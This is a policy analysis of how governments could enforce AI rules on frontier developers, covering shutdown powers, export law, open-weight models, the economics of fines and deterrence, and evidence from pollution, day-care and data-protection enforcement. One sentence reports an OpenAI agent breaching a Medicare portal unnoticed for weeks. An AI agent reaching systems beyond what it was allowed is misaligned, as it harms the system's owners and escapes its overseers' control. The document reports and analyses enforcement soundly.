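A judge can also use the All Writs Act of 1789 to make an outsider help carry out a court order. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court let a judge require a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialed from a suspect's phones. But in 2016 a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone, partly because Congress had considered imposing such a duty and hadn't done so. A cloud company could make the same argument if Congress failed to pass the Kill Switch Act.

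Without a court order, the government might use export law. The regulations forbid storing, financing or servicing an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. If Anthropic had kept serving foreigners in June, the Commerce Department could have warned the companies hosting its models that they were breaking this rule. That warning would have depended on the disputed theory that using a model remotely counts as an export.

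American officials have no clear authority to make a data-center operator turn off a model. The Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or a threat of war, but treating a data center as such a facility would stretch the definition. Cutting off the building's electricity would also shut down every other customer's systems there.

In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed an amendment that would allow regulations letting a minister shut down data centers, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency (UK Parliament, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide secure communication channels and hold regular drills. If an operator broke these rules, officials could close the premises, although the High Court could cancel their measures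 and order compensation.

The government resisted a similar amendment in the House of Lords, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. That is true of a model running in Virginia, which would keep running if a minister closed a data center near London. The argument is weaker against a power to close a British data center that hosts a dangerous model. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were themselves considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security.

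Chip suppliers could do the least in an emergency, because the chips they have already sold would keep working. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid license, according to Axios. Officials could then stop a model by cutting off authorization for the chips it runs on. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. No American law requires developers to use such chips.

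Export law reaches some chips after their sale. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's November rule on computing power for Chinese companies also covers chips already installed in overseas data centers. The rule could make it harder for a Chinese developer to rent computers abroad, but it wouldn't affect an American developer's own data center.

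### Foreign developers and published weights

Governments have much less control over a developer with no staff, money or servers in their country. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made changes, and restored it about four weeks later. When the authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority still ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians could run their own copies despite the order.

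A government can instead punish domestic companies that connect a foreign developer to users. A 2024 American law threatened app stores and hosting companies with penalties of up to $5,000 per user if they kept serving TikTok while it remained under Chinese control. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. TikTok shut down in the United States for less than a day, then returned after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. The law was written for apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and no comparable statute covers foreign AI models in general.

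The British government proposed a broader approach in October. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalize those that refused. The clause could cover a developer because a British energy company used its model.

The developer could respond by withdrawing from Britain. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. These figures alone don't show how many delays had causes other than regulation, which Smith blames. They suggest that companies have so far released most models in both markets despite the rules. A developer would lose far more customers by leaving the EU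 than by leaving Britain, so a threat to leave the EU is probably less credible.

A developer could also move to another country. Copying the weights abroad might take hours, but replacing a large data center and its power supply could take years, and many researchers might refuse to move. The company would still have to follow American law when serving American customers. Moving the weights abroad to evade an injunction could be contempt of court. A developer would have more freedom to move before any order existed, because the Commerce Department has withdrawn its general license requirement for exporting the weights of advanced models.

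Open-weight models also limit how long a shutdown can help. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is similar for dangerous abilities, stopping a closed model might give banks and hospitals about four months to fix their software before anyone could download a comparable model. The delay would be longer if open-weight developers also withheld such models, but some of them are in China, where an American injunction would have little force.

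In August, Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to act that year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models would match the general ability of August's best closed models by about December. The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't cover a company that published such a model without running a service for it. The secretary could still send an order to a large American cloud company that hosted the model, but only if that company had earned at least $500 million from it the year before.

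## When a penalty outweighs the gain from noncompliance

A developer that can obey an order may still profit more by ignoring it. This depends on what the company would gain and on the size, likelihood and timing of the penalty.

The American economist Gary Becker published the standard analysis of this choice in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that essay, he assumes that people break a law when they expect to get more from it than from anything else they could do with the same time and resources. He meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offenses as well as robbery. For a company that cares only about money, a simplified version is that a penalty F with probability p deters a breach worth G if

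pF > G

A 25 percent chance of a $100 million fine therefore deters a breach worth $20 million but not one worth $30 million.

A fine that arrives years later matters less, because the company can use the money in the meantime. If the company could earn a return of r a year and the fine arrives after t years, the condition becomes

pF / (1 + r)^t > G

European law allows long delays before a fine. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission has five years from the end of a breach to fine an AI provider. The five years start again whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. At a return of 15 percent a year, a fine imposed after five years would have about half the present value of an immediate one, and after ten years about a quarter.

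### A worked example

Suppose that in November 2026 Anthropic had broken a European safety duty to release a model two months early. (Nobody has accused it of this.) Suppose also that the model brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, and that competitors would have overtaken the model on the same date whenever it was released, so the early release added two months of sales rather than just making the same sales earlier.

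Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a year, was $81 billion on October 31 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026), up from $47 billion in May (Fortune, 2026). G is a tenth of the $81 billion run rate over two months, or $1.35 billion.

If the Commission could fine Anthropic 3 percent of its run rate, the maximum would be $2.43 billion. A fine of that size would deter the breach only if its probability exceeded 56 percent. If the fine came three years later and Anthropic could earn 15 percent a year on its money, the probability would have to exceed 84 percent. These percentages would be the same for a company of any size, because the gain and the fine are both shares of its revenue.

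But the Commission can't base the fine on a developer's run rate. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act limits the fine to 3 percent of worldwide turnover "in the preceding financial year", but doesn't specify what the year must precede. In competition cases, the EU's General Court normally uses the last full business year before the Commission's decision. It makes an exception for a company that was winding down its business, but not for one whose sales fell sharply in an otherwise normal year. No court has decided whether the same approach applies to AI fines. If it does, unusually fast growth probably wouldn't justify an exception either.

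This matters a great deal for Anthropic, whose revenue was only $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If fourth-quarter sales matched October's run rate of $81 billion a year, the 2026 total would be about $53.5 billion. The table assumes this, and that revenue stays at $81 billion a year afterward.

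| Date of decision | Turnover used | Maximum fine | Value in November 2026, at 15% a year | Probability needed to deter a $1.35 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $4.6 billion (2025) | $0.14 billion | $0.14 billion | Even certainty is not enough |
| November 2027 | $53.5 billion (2026) | $1.61 billion | $1.40 billion | 97% |
| November 2028 | $81 billion (2027) | $2.43 billion | $1.84 billion | 73% |
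| November 2029 | $81 billion (2028) | $2.43 billion | $1.60 billion | 84% |

The maximum fine would rise almost twelvefold from December 31, 2026, to January 1, 2027. The Commission probably could not finish such a case by December, since it must give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. While a company is growing this fast, delay can strengthen a European fine because turnover rises faster than the value of the money falls, but delay weakens the fine once growth slows.

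The table assumes the maximum fine, so it may overstate the penalty the Commission would impose. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, and a first breach lasting two months might bring a much smaller fine.

It is also harsh because revenue overstates the gain. A developer has to pay for the computing power it uses to serve customers. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin was 15 percent that quarter. At that margin, the early release would have earned about $200 million in profit, and a probability of 11 to 15 percent would be enough to deter the breach in the last three rows. A fine based on 2025 turnover still wouldn't deter it.

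But the early customers could be worth much more than two months of profit. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A bank that adopted the new model in November might spend far more the next year and never try the competitor's. Whether the penalty outweighs the gain therefore depends more on the estimate of the gain than on anything in the law, and officials would have to base that estimate on figures that mostly only the company has.

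### A million dollars, or 20 million a day

California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation is far too small to deter this breach. At October's run rate, Anthropic took in about $222 million a day, or $1 million every six and a half minutes. California would have to prove 1,350 violations before the maximum penalties equaled the $1.35 billion in extra revenue.

The penalty can still deter breaches that save a company little. If publishing a transparency report takes $200,000 of staff time, a developer that thinks it has more than a 20 percent chance of paying $1 million should publish the report. Deterrence is weaker when compliance would delay a release, because the developer then compares the penalty with lost sales rather than the cost of writing a document.

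The proposed AI Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order is harder to assess, because the gain from defiance depends on which models the order covers. If it covered a model that brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, defiance would preserve about $22 million a day in revenue, slightly more than the penalty, but at a 15 percent margin only about $3 million of that would be profit, so the company would lose money by defying the order. If the order covered every model the company sold, the same margin would give a profit of about $33 million a day, which exceeds the penalty.

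That comparison leaves out the contempt fines and possible jail terms that would follow if a judge ordered the company to stop and it refused, as well as the customers who would leave a company that was openly defying the government. The daily penalty has an advantage over an ordinary fine in that p is close to 1, because the government already knows about the order and can check whether the model is still running.

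### Why stopping sales works differently

A fine takes money from the company after it has made its gain, while an order to stop selling the model cuts the gain short. If Anthropic released a model two months early and officials took it off the market on the third day, the company would get three days of extra sales, about $67 million in revenue, and lose the rest of G.

Officials who issue such an order don't need to know how much the company stood to gain, and if they act quickly, they avoid most of the problem of delay. Under its July 2026 regulation, the Commission can act faster than the full procedure for a fine allows, by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. It can order them only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the evidence shows a breach at first sight. A developer might object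 that the Commission had no authority to give itself this power, because the AI Act only told it to write procedures for fines. No court has considered this objection.

A ban can also cost a company far more than it gained from the breach. A worldwide ban on all of Anthropic's models would wipe out the $1.35 billion in extra revenue in about six days. Every further day would punish the company and its customers, including hospitals and banks that had done nothing wrong. If a court later overturned the ban, nobody could give back the lost sales, whereas a government can repay a mistaken fine with interest.

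A sales ban has little effect on a developer that wants the model mainly for its own research. An order would also have to cover internal use, which officials would find harder to monitor for compliance.

### Harms larger than the company

A fine or damages award can take only what a company has. Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court awards "judgment proof." In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that people who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up dangerous activities.

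Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and its developer could remove the danger for $4 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the precaution is worth the money. But if the developer could pay at most $150 billion in damages, its own expected loss is only $1.5 billion, so a developer that weighed only these amounts would skip the precaution.

These figures are close to Anthropic's. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on September 30, before it raised more by selling shares. Victims might not get all of that, because lenders could withdraw the credit after a disaster, and suppliers that Anthropic has promised about $895 billion in future spending would have their own claims.

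But shareholders could lose much more than the company's cash. Anthropic's shares, including options and other securities, were worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing in November. If a catastrophe would wipe out that value, a 1 percent chance of one would cost shareholders $15 billion in expectation, which is a good reason to spend $4 billion on prevention. The limit Shavell described is therefore more worrying for a start-up worth $2 billion, whose owners would have only $20 million at stake in expectation, and for a large developer already close to failure.

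One remedy is to make companies prove in advance that they can pay. American coal companies must post a bond before opening a surface mine, and the government can use it to restore the land if they go bankrupt. A government could require a bond or insurance before a large training run. This would also shorten the delay in the formula, because the government would already hold the money or have an insurer's promise to pay. But large developers could afford a bond much more easily than smaller competitors. And no insurer could cover $1 trillion, so for the worst harms governments would still need rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

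### Executives and their own money

Becker's formula also treats a company as one person, but the executives who decide to break a rule bear very little of the fine. An executive who owns 0.1 percent of a company loses $1.6 million in share value if the company is fined $1.6 billion. The executive might gain much more if the early release raised the share price, and might have left before the company is fined.

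*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats the choice between fines and prison as one of the basic questions of enforcement. Economists usually recommend using fines first, because fines only transfer money, while prison costs the public money and takes away the prisoner's work. Prison becomes more useful when offenders can't pay a large enough fine, or when someone else pays it for them.

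Neither Article 101 nor the penalty section of California's SB 53 lets officials fine an executive. Other laws do punish individuals, including the export rules under which Anthropic's staff could have faced prison in June. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and those who willfully certify a false one face up to 20 years in prison. Britain's Online Safety Act lets prosecutors charge a named senior manager who doesn't take reasonable steps to make the company answer the regulator's demands for information.

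American food law goes further and can hold executives criminally liable for violations they took no part in. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 because rats had contaminated food in one of its warehouses. The government had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and hadn't done so.

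If AI law copied that rule, executives might take warnings from their safety staff more seriously. They might also refuse to approve useful work, or push responsibility onto a junior manager with little power. A narrower rule modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley seems safer. It could require a named executive to certify that a safety report was complete, and punish only those who knew it wasn't. Executives would then have a reason to ask questions before signing, without having to guarantee that a model would never do harm. A few might prefer not to know about gaps in the report, so the law would also have to require them to make reasonable inquiries.

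### When rivals gain from restraint

The worked example counted two months of sales, but developers may be competing for much more. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which invested about $1.5 billion in Anthropic before its listing, told reporters that most of the value "will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". If an early release raised Anthropic's chance of keeping its $1.5 trillion value by one percentage point, the release would be worth $15 billion, more than nine times the maximum fine based on estimated 2026 turnover.

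*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

The model also includes a measure of "enmity" between teams. A team with zero enmity values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of one considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

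Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one leads by 0.3. With enmity at one, the leader can raise its safety level only to 0.3, because above that the other team could drop its own safety work and overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. With enmity at 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, because the other team has less reason to risk a disaster in order to win.

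A penalty for poor safety work could help if it applied to both teams, because cutting corners to overtake the leader would then be expensive. If the other team were in a country without such a law, the leader would have to choose between paying the penalty and losing the race. In Becker's formula, G therefore depends partly on whether the company expects its rivals to obey. A government can make a fine of the same size a stronger deterrent by convincing each developer that the others will face it too.

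The model's most surprising result is that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's abilities. Laws that make developers publish what their AI systems can do could therefore increase the danger, which might be a reason to send some test results to regulators in confidence. But developers already learn a good deal about one another by using released systems, so published safety reports may not intensify the race much.

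More recent models suggest that punishment can also be excessive. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), The Anh Han and colleagues simulated companies racing to develop AI, either safely but slowly or quickly with some risk. Punishing the risky companies made the race safer under some conditions, but it held back innovation when the risk was low enough to be worth taking. Rewarding safe companies avoided this problem, although a real government would have to pay for the rewards.

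A follow-up study by the same group, *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape From Over-regulation in AI Development* (2022), let simulated companies choose whether to promise to act safely, and punished only those that broke their promise. This worked better than punishing every risky company. The result gives some support to SB 53, which penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, but the resemblance is limited because California requires large developers to have a framework. The companies in these simulations also imitate whichever strategy earns the most, while real executives can lobby, negotiate or write a vaguer promise.

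### If the developer expects to outgrow the penalty

A developer might also think that a fine would never matter. Its leaders might believe that they are about to build a system so powerful that the government would depend on them, or that the economy would change so much that a few billion dollars meant little. If they put the probability of this at q, the condition becomes

pF(1 − q) / (1 + r)^t > G

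If q is 50 percent, every probability in the table doubles, and even the easiest case becomes impossible because it rises from 73 to 146 percent. G would probably be much larger too, because winning such a race would be worth more than any ordinary product. Raising the fine doesn't help much against a company that is confident it will never have to pay. Governments would need sanctions that take effect immediately, such as cutting off sales or computing power, or personal penalties that don't depend on money keeping its value.

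It is hard to know whether any developer's leaders think this way. Anthropic has made very large long-term spending commitments and sold shares to the public, and it switched off two models within hours of receiving an order it considered unjustified. This conduct suggests that its leaders expect contracts and courts to keep mattering. But leaders who privately thought the law would soon become irrelevant could do all of this as a precaution.

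### The case against very high penalties

If officials catch only a few violators, the obvious remedy is to raise the fine. The standard way to set it is to divide the harm by the probability of punishment. If a breach does $100 million in harm and has a 2 percent chance of being punished, the fine would be $5 billion.

The calculation ignores the side effects of the fine. Friedman (1981) argues in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* that the best punishment also depends on the cost of punishing more or less, so it may be higher or lower than the damage done. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that Becker himself thought a society should tolerate some offending, because preventing all of it would cost more than the offenses do.

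A very large fine can make even honest companies too cautious, because officials make mistakes and laws are often unclear. Suppose a developer that obeys the law still has a 2 percent chance of receiving the $5 billion fine by mistake when it releases a model. Its expected loss from the fine would be $100 million, so it would hold back any model it expected to earn less than that. Some of those models might help doctors or programmers and pose no unusual danger. This drawback seems acceptable for a duty that is easy to understand, such as reporting the theft of a model's weights, but much less so for a duty to take "reasonable" precautions.

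Heavy fines also make it more profitable to hide a violation. If deleting some records would reduce the chance of punishment from 10 percent to 5 percent, a company facing a $100 million fine would cut its expected fine by $5 million, while one facing a $5 billion fine would cut it by $250 million. The government might have to spend more on investigators to keep the chance of punishment from falling.

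People may also hesitate to impose a punishment that seems excessive. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare the defendant. A judge could similarly look for a reason to find no violation if the penalty for a late report would bankrupt the developer. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly thought the probability of conviction affected offending more than the severity of the sentence. If they were right, a government would deter more violations by hiring investigators than by greatly increasing the fine.

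If every breach carries the same huge penalty, a developer that has committed a small one has no reason to stop there. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand. Similarly, a developer that already faced the maximum fine for missing a reporting deadline would have little more to lose by falsifying the report. The largest penalties therefore need to be reserved for deception and for defying orders.

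Officials can abuse a penalty just by threatening it, because a company facing a ruinous fine may give in to a demand it could have defeated in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth may have hoped for this when he threatened Anthropic in February. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that Minnesota's penalties for breaking its railroad rate laws were unconstitutional because they were so high that the railroads couldn't risk disobeying the laws to test them in court. A developer might make the same argument against a fine of $20 million a day. The government could reply that under the Kill Switch Act a company can obey first, appeal, and restart the model if it wins.

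The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution also forbids excessive fines. In 1994 Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash without filing the report the law required. The money was lawfully his, but the government wanted to keep all of it. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this would be grossly disproportionate to the offense of failing to report it. A developer facing a multibillion-dollar fine for a missing safety report would cite the case, although the Court has never decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies.

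## Evidence on whether sanctions change corporate behavior

Regulators have so far fined too few frontier AI developers for researchers to tell whether companies weigh penalties against gains as the theory predicts. Most of the evidence comes from other industries, especially polluting ones, for which American regulators have decades of records.

### Reviews of corporate crime

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of how governments deter corporate crime. It sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions such as fines, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Mixtures consistently reduced offending by companies. Among the measures used alone, only regulatory policy reduced it significantly, and not in every type of study.

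Even mixed measures had only a small effect. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by the same team, found an average correlation of 0.114 between mixed measures and lower offending by companies, based on six results. That accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in offending. For punitive sanctions alone, the average correlation was 0.083, based on ten results, and was not statistically significant. The results for regulatory policy conflicted. Eight comparisons between groups of companies showed a large average benefit, while eighteen correlations averaged slightly below zero.

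These averages could understate how well fines deter violations. Most of the studies compared companies at a single point in time, and regulators tend to punish the worst offenders, so punished companies can have more violations even if punishment deters them. The averages could also overstate deterrence, since Simpson and colleagues found that studies with weaker designs tended to find stronger effects.

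"Corporate crime" also covers violations as different as price-fixing and failing to file a report. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) later warned, in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, that averaging studies of such a loosely defined subject is problematic. A study of one industry and one kind of violation is easier to interpret.

### Fines at paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills. Each mill had to report its discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the researchers could compare them with its legal limits. The records, from 1988 to 1996, contained 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

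After a regulator fined a mill, the probability of a violation at mills across the state fell by about 64 percent in the first year and was still about 27 percent lower in the second. The fined mill responded only slightly more than the others. Mill managers apparently didn't know how strict their regulator was and learned from how it treated other mills.

Whether there was a fine mattered more than its size. Raising a fine by 1 percent reduced violations by only another 0.11 percent. If that relationship held for bigger changes, doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7 percent.

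Regulators also issued 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine, and Shimshack and Ward found no effect from them. Inspections did reduce violations, but an extra inspection reduced them by much less than an extra fine did.

The study includes only two dozen fines, and the mills supplied the pollution data themselves. But employees could go to jail for falsifying the reports, and the mills didn't report noticeably more violations when an inspector was present. Violations might also have fallen without a fine because a bad period had ended. However, the average fine came more than five months after the violation, and the bad periods in the data lasted no more than about three months.

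The study may also explain why the broader reviews found so little effect from punishment. According to Shimshack and Ward, earlier studies of individual plants had looked only at how the punished plant behaved afterward. Those studies would have missed most of the benefit the two found, which came from unpunished plants.

*The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews the research on pollution and concludes that enforcement reduces violations both at the targeted plant and at others. Enforcement also significantly reduces emissions, so companies are doing more than improving their paperwork.

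Fines may not be the only reason enforcement changes corporate behavior, because they are often the smallest cost a company faces in an enforcement case. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* reports that US enforcement actions in fiscal year 2011 brought in $168 million in fines but required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control. A company that sees a competitor fined $48,000 may worry more about having to buy new equipment than about the fine.

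### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also make people behave worse. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied late pickups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centers began fining parents 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for arriving at least 10 minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

At the six centers, late pickups rose from an average of 8 a week per center to about 16 while the fine was in force. The centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but late pickups still averaged almost 19 a week over the final month. At the four other centers, the number stayed around 8 to 10 throughout.

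Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned from the fine how little they risked by being late. Before, a parent who was often late might have worried that the center would do something serious, such as expel the child. Parents could infer from the fine that the worst consequence was a charge of 10 shekels, less than a babysitter earned in an hour, and they remembered this after the fine was removed.

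The mill study relies on a similar idea, that a fine shows how the regulator will respond. But the mills had seen regulators ignore most violations, so a fine made the regulator look stricter. The day-care center looked more lenient after it introduced a fine, because parents had feared something worse.

A developer's lawyers can read the maximum penalty in the statute, so a first fine will surprise them less than the day-care fine surprised parents. But they don't know whether a regulator would also seek an order to stop selling a model. If the first serious violation of an AI law led only to a $1 million fine, other developers might conclude that they could budget for such fines. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped parents from coming late.

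### Companies that keep offending

Large companies often break the law again after being punished. In *White Collar Crime* (1949), the sociologist Edwin Sutherland counted 980 decisions by courts and agencies against 70 large American corporations, an average of 14 each. All but two of the corporations had more than one. In 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that between 10 and 20 percent of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before.

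These figures don't prove that punishment failed. A corporation with 100,000 employees has more opportunities to break the law than one with 50, and nobody knows how often the larger corporation would have offended without the earlier penalties. At the paper mills, however, smaller plants were more likely to violate their limits.

Regulators may also hesitate to keep punishing a large company. Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that imposing sanctions is politically difficult for regulators, because they face pressure from industry, politicians and local communities. A major local employer can probably exert more of this pressure than a small company.

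### The record of data-protection fines

Data protection is a closer comparison to AI, because regulators have fined some of the same companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover, compared with 3 percent for general-purpose models under the AI Act. But regulators have sometimes taken years to impose fines.

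| Case | Complaint | Fine | Time from complaint to fine | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's consent for personalized ads (France) | May 2018 | €50 million, January 2019 | 8 months | France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020 |
| Meta's legal basis for personalized ads (Ireland) | May 2018 | €390 million, January 2023 | 4 years and 7 months | Meta appealed |
| Meta's transfers of data to the United States (Ireland) | June 2013 | €1.2 billion, May 2023 | Almost 10 years | Meta appealed |

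The Irish regulator can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, so an appeal postpones payment. The ten-year case is extreme because the complaint was older than the GDPR and the EU's highest court considered related questions twice during that time.

The case over Meta's personalized ads shows how a company can pay a fine for past conduct without changing much. In January 2023, the Irish regulator found that Meta could not justify the ads by its contract with users and gave it three months to comply. In April, Meta switched its legal justification to a "legitimate interest" in showing the ads and kept showing them.

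That July, the EU's Court of Justice cast serious doubt on this argument, and Norway's regulator temporarily banned the practice there. When Meta didn't comply, the regulator began fining it 1 million kroner (then about $100,000) a day. Meta said in August that it intended to ask European users for consent. On October 27, the European Data Protection Board told Ireland's regulator to extend the ban across the European Economic Area, and three days later Meta announced the details of its new system.

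Norway's daily fine was tiny for Meta, which took in about $370 million a day that year. The court ruling and the threat of a ban across Europe seem much more likely to have changed Meta's behavior. Under the new system, users had to either accept the ads or pay for a subscription. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for this system under a different law.

France had more success with a precise order. In January 2022 its regulator fined Google €150 million for making cookies, the small files that track people's browsing, harder to refuse than to accept. It gave Google three months to fix this, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Google introduced a "reject all" button in April. In September 2025 the same regulator fined Google €325 million, partly over cookies placed when people created accounts. Google had fixed the specific fault but, at least in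 the regulator's view, hadn't become more careful about cookies in general.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, these sites cut their use of outside technology companies, such as advertising networks, by about 15 percent for European visitors. The reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018. The sites may have prepared for strict enforcement and relaxed when it didn't come, but they may also have found lawful ways to bring the outside companies back.

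### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have long thought that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity. Nagin's *Deterrence* restates the conclusion of his 2013 review that the certainty of being caught matters most.

Much of Nagin's evidence concerns prison. In Florida, young people face much harsher courts once they turn 18, but a careful study found no clear drop in offending at that age. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. The law reduced their arrests by about 20 percent, a modest effect for such a severe sentence. He concludes that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little.

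The threatened penalty still has to be unpleasant. In one experiment, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail. The Haifa parents also knew they would be caught, but a fine of 10 shekels was too small to deter them.

These findings may not apply fully to companies. A teenager may not think about how sentences change at eighteen, while a company can ask its lawyers to calculate the maximum fine. Arrest also brings shame and can lead to a person losing their job. An investigation can hurt a company similarly, but studies of share prices suggest that its reputation suffers mainly when it has harmed its customers or investors. Nagin also notes that postponing a fine is always advantageous, whereas a person might want to get a prison sentence over with.

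Studies of regulation give mixed results on whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters companies more. The mill study supports certainty, because a fine's existence mattered more than its size. But it also cites Sarah Stafford (2002), who found that companies broke hazardous-waste rules less often after the maximum penalty increased. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, cites two papers that found severity more effective and says no earlier study had formally compared the two using real regulatory compliance. The evidence that certainty matters more is therefore weaker for companies than for street crime.

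A regulator with a limited budget should probably start by catching more violations if its penalties are already large enough to hurt companies. If they aren't, it will mainly impose more small penalties.

### How far this applies to AI developers

Italy is the most direct test of both kinds of sanction on a frontier developer. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of Italy's 2023 order against it. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the relevant period and that it would appeal. The fine came 20 months after the changes, so it can't have caused them, although the possibility of a fine might have contributed.

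There is also some evidence from New York City, which since July 2023 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit of them. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools. The law also lets employers judge for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to be covered, so outsiders can't tell who is breaking it.

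In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. These companies were employers rather than AI developers, but they had little reason to fear being caught or the size of the penalty.

Whether fines would work better on frontier developers depends partly on how many there are. When a regulator fined one paper mill, other mills learned how it treated companies like them. The handful of frontier AI developers would all hear about a fine within hours, but they might not draw the same lesson. After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, another developer could have attributed this to Anthropic's quarrel with the defense secretary and decided that it was not at risk itself. A fine would probably influence competitors more if the regulator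 applied a published standard and had no obvious grudge against the fined company.

AI violations are also much harder to detect. The mills measured their pollution every month against a numerical limit, but no equivalent number shows whether a developer has taken enough care. Even OpenAI may not have noticed its agent's breach of the Medicare portal for weeks. The mill study is a better guide to duties that officials can easily check, such as publishing a summary of training data, and offers little guidance on promises to use "appropriate" safeguards.

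The two industries are most alike in their regular contact with regulators, at least as the laws are written. Inspectors visited each mill about 1.1 times a year, in addition to reading its monthly reports. California's quarterly risk summaries and Illinois's annual audits could be part of the mixture of inspection, advice and punishment that worked best in the reviews, but only if regulators have staff who understand the reports. Regulators would also have to keep penalizing violations, because the effect of a fine on the mills shrank by more than half in the second year, and a developer might have replaced its best model several times by then.

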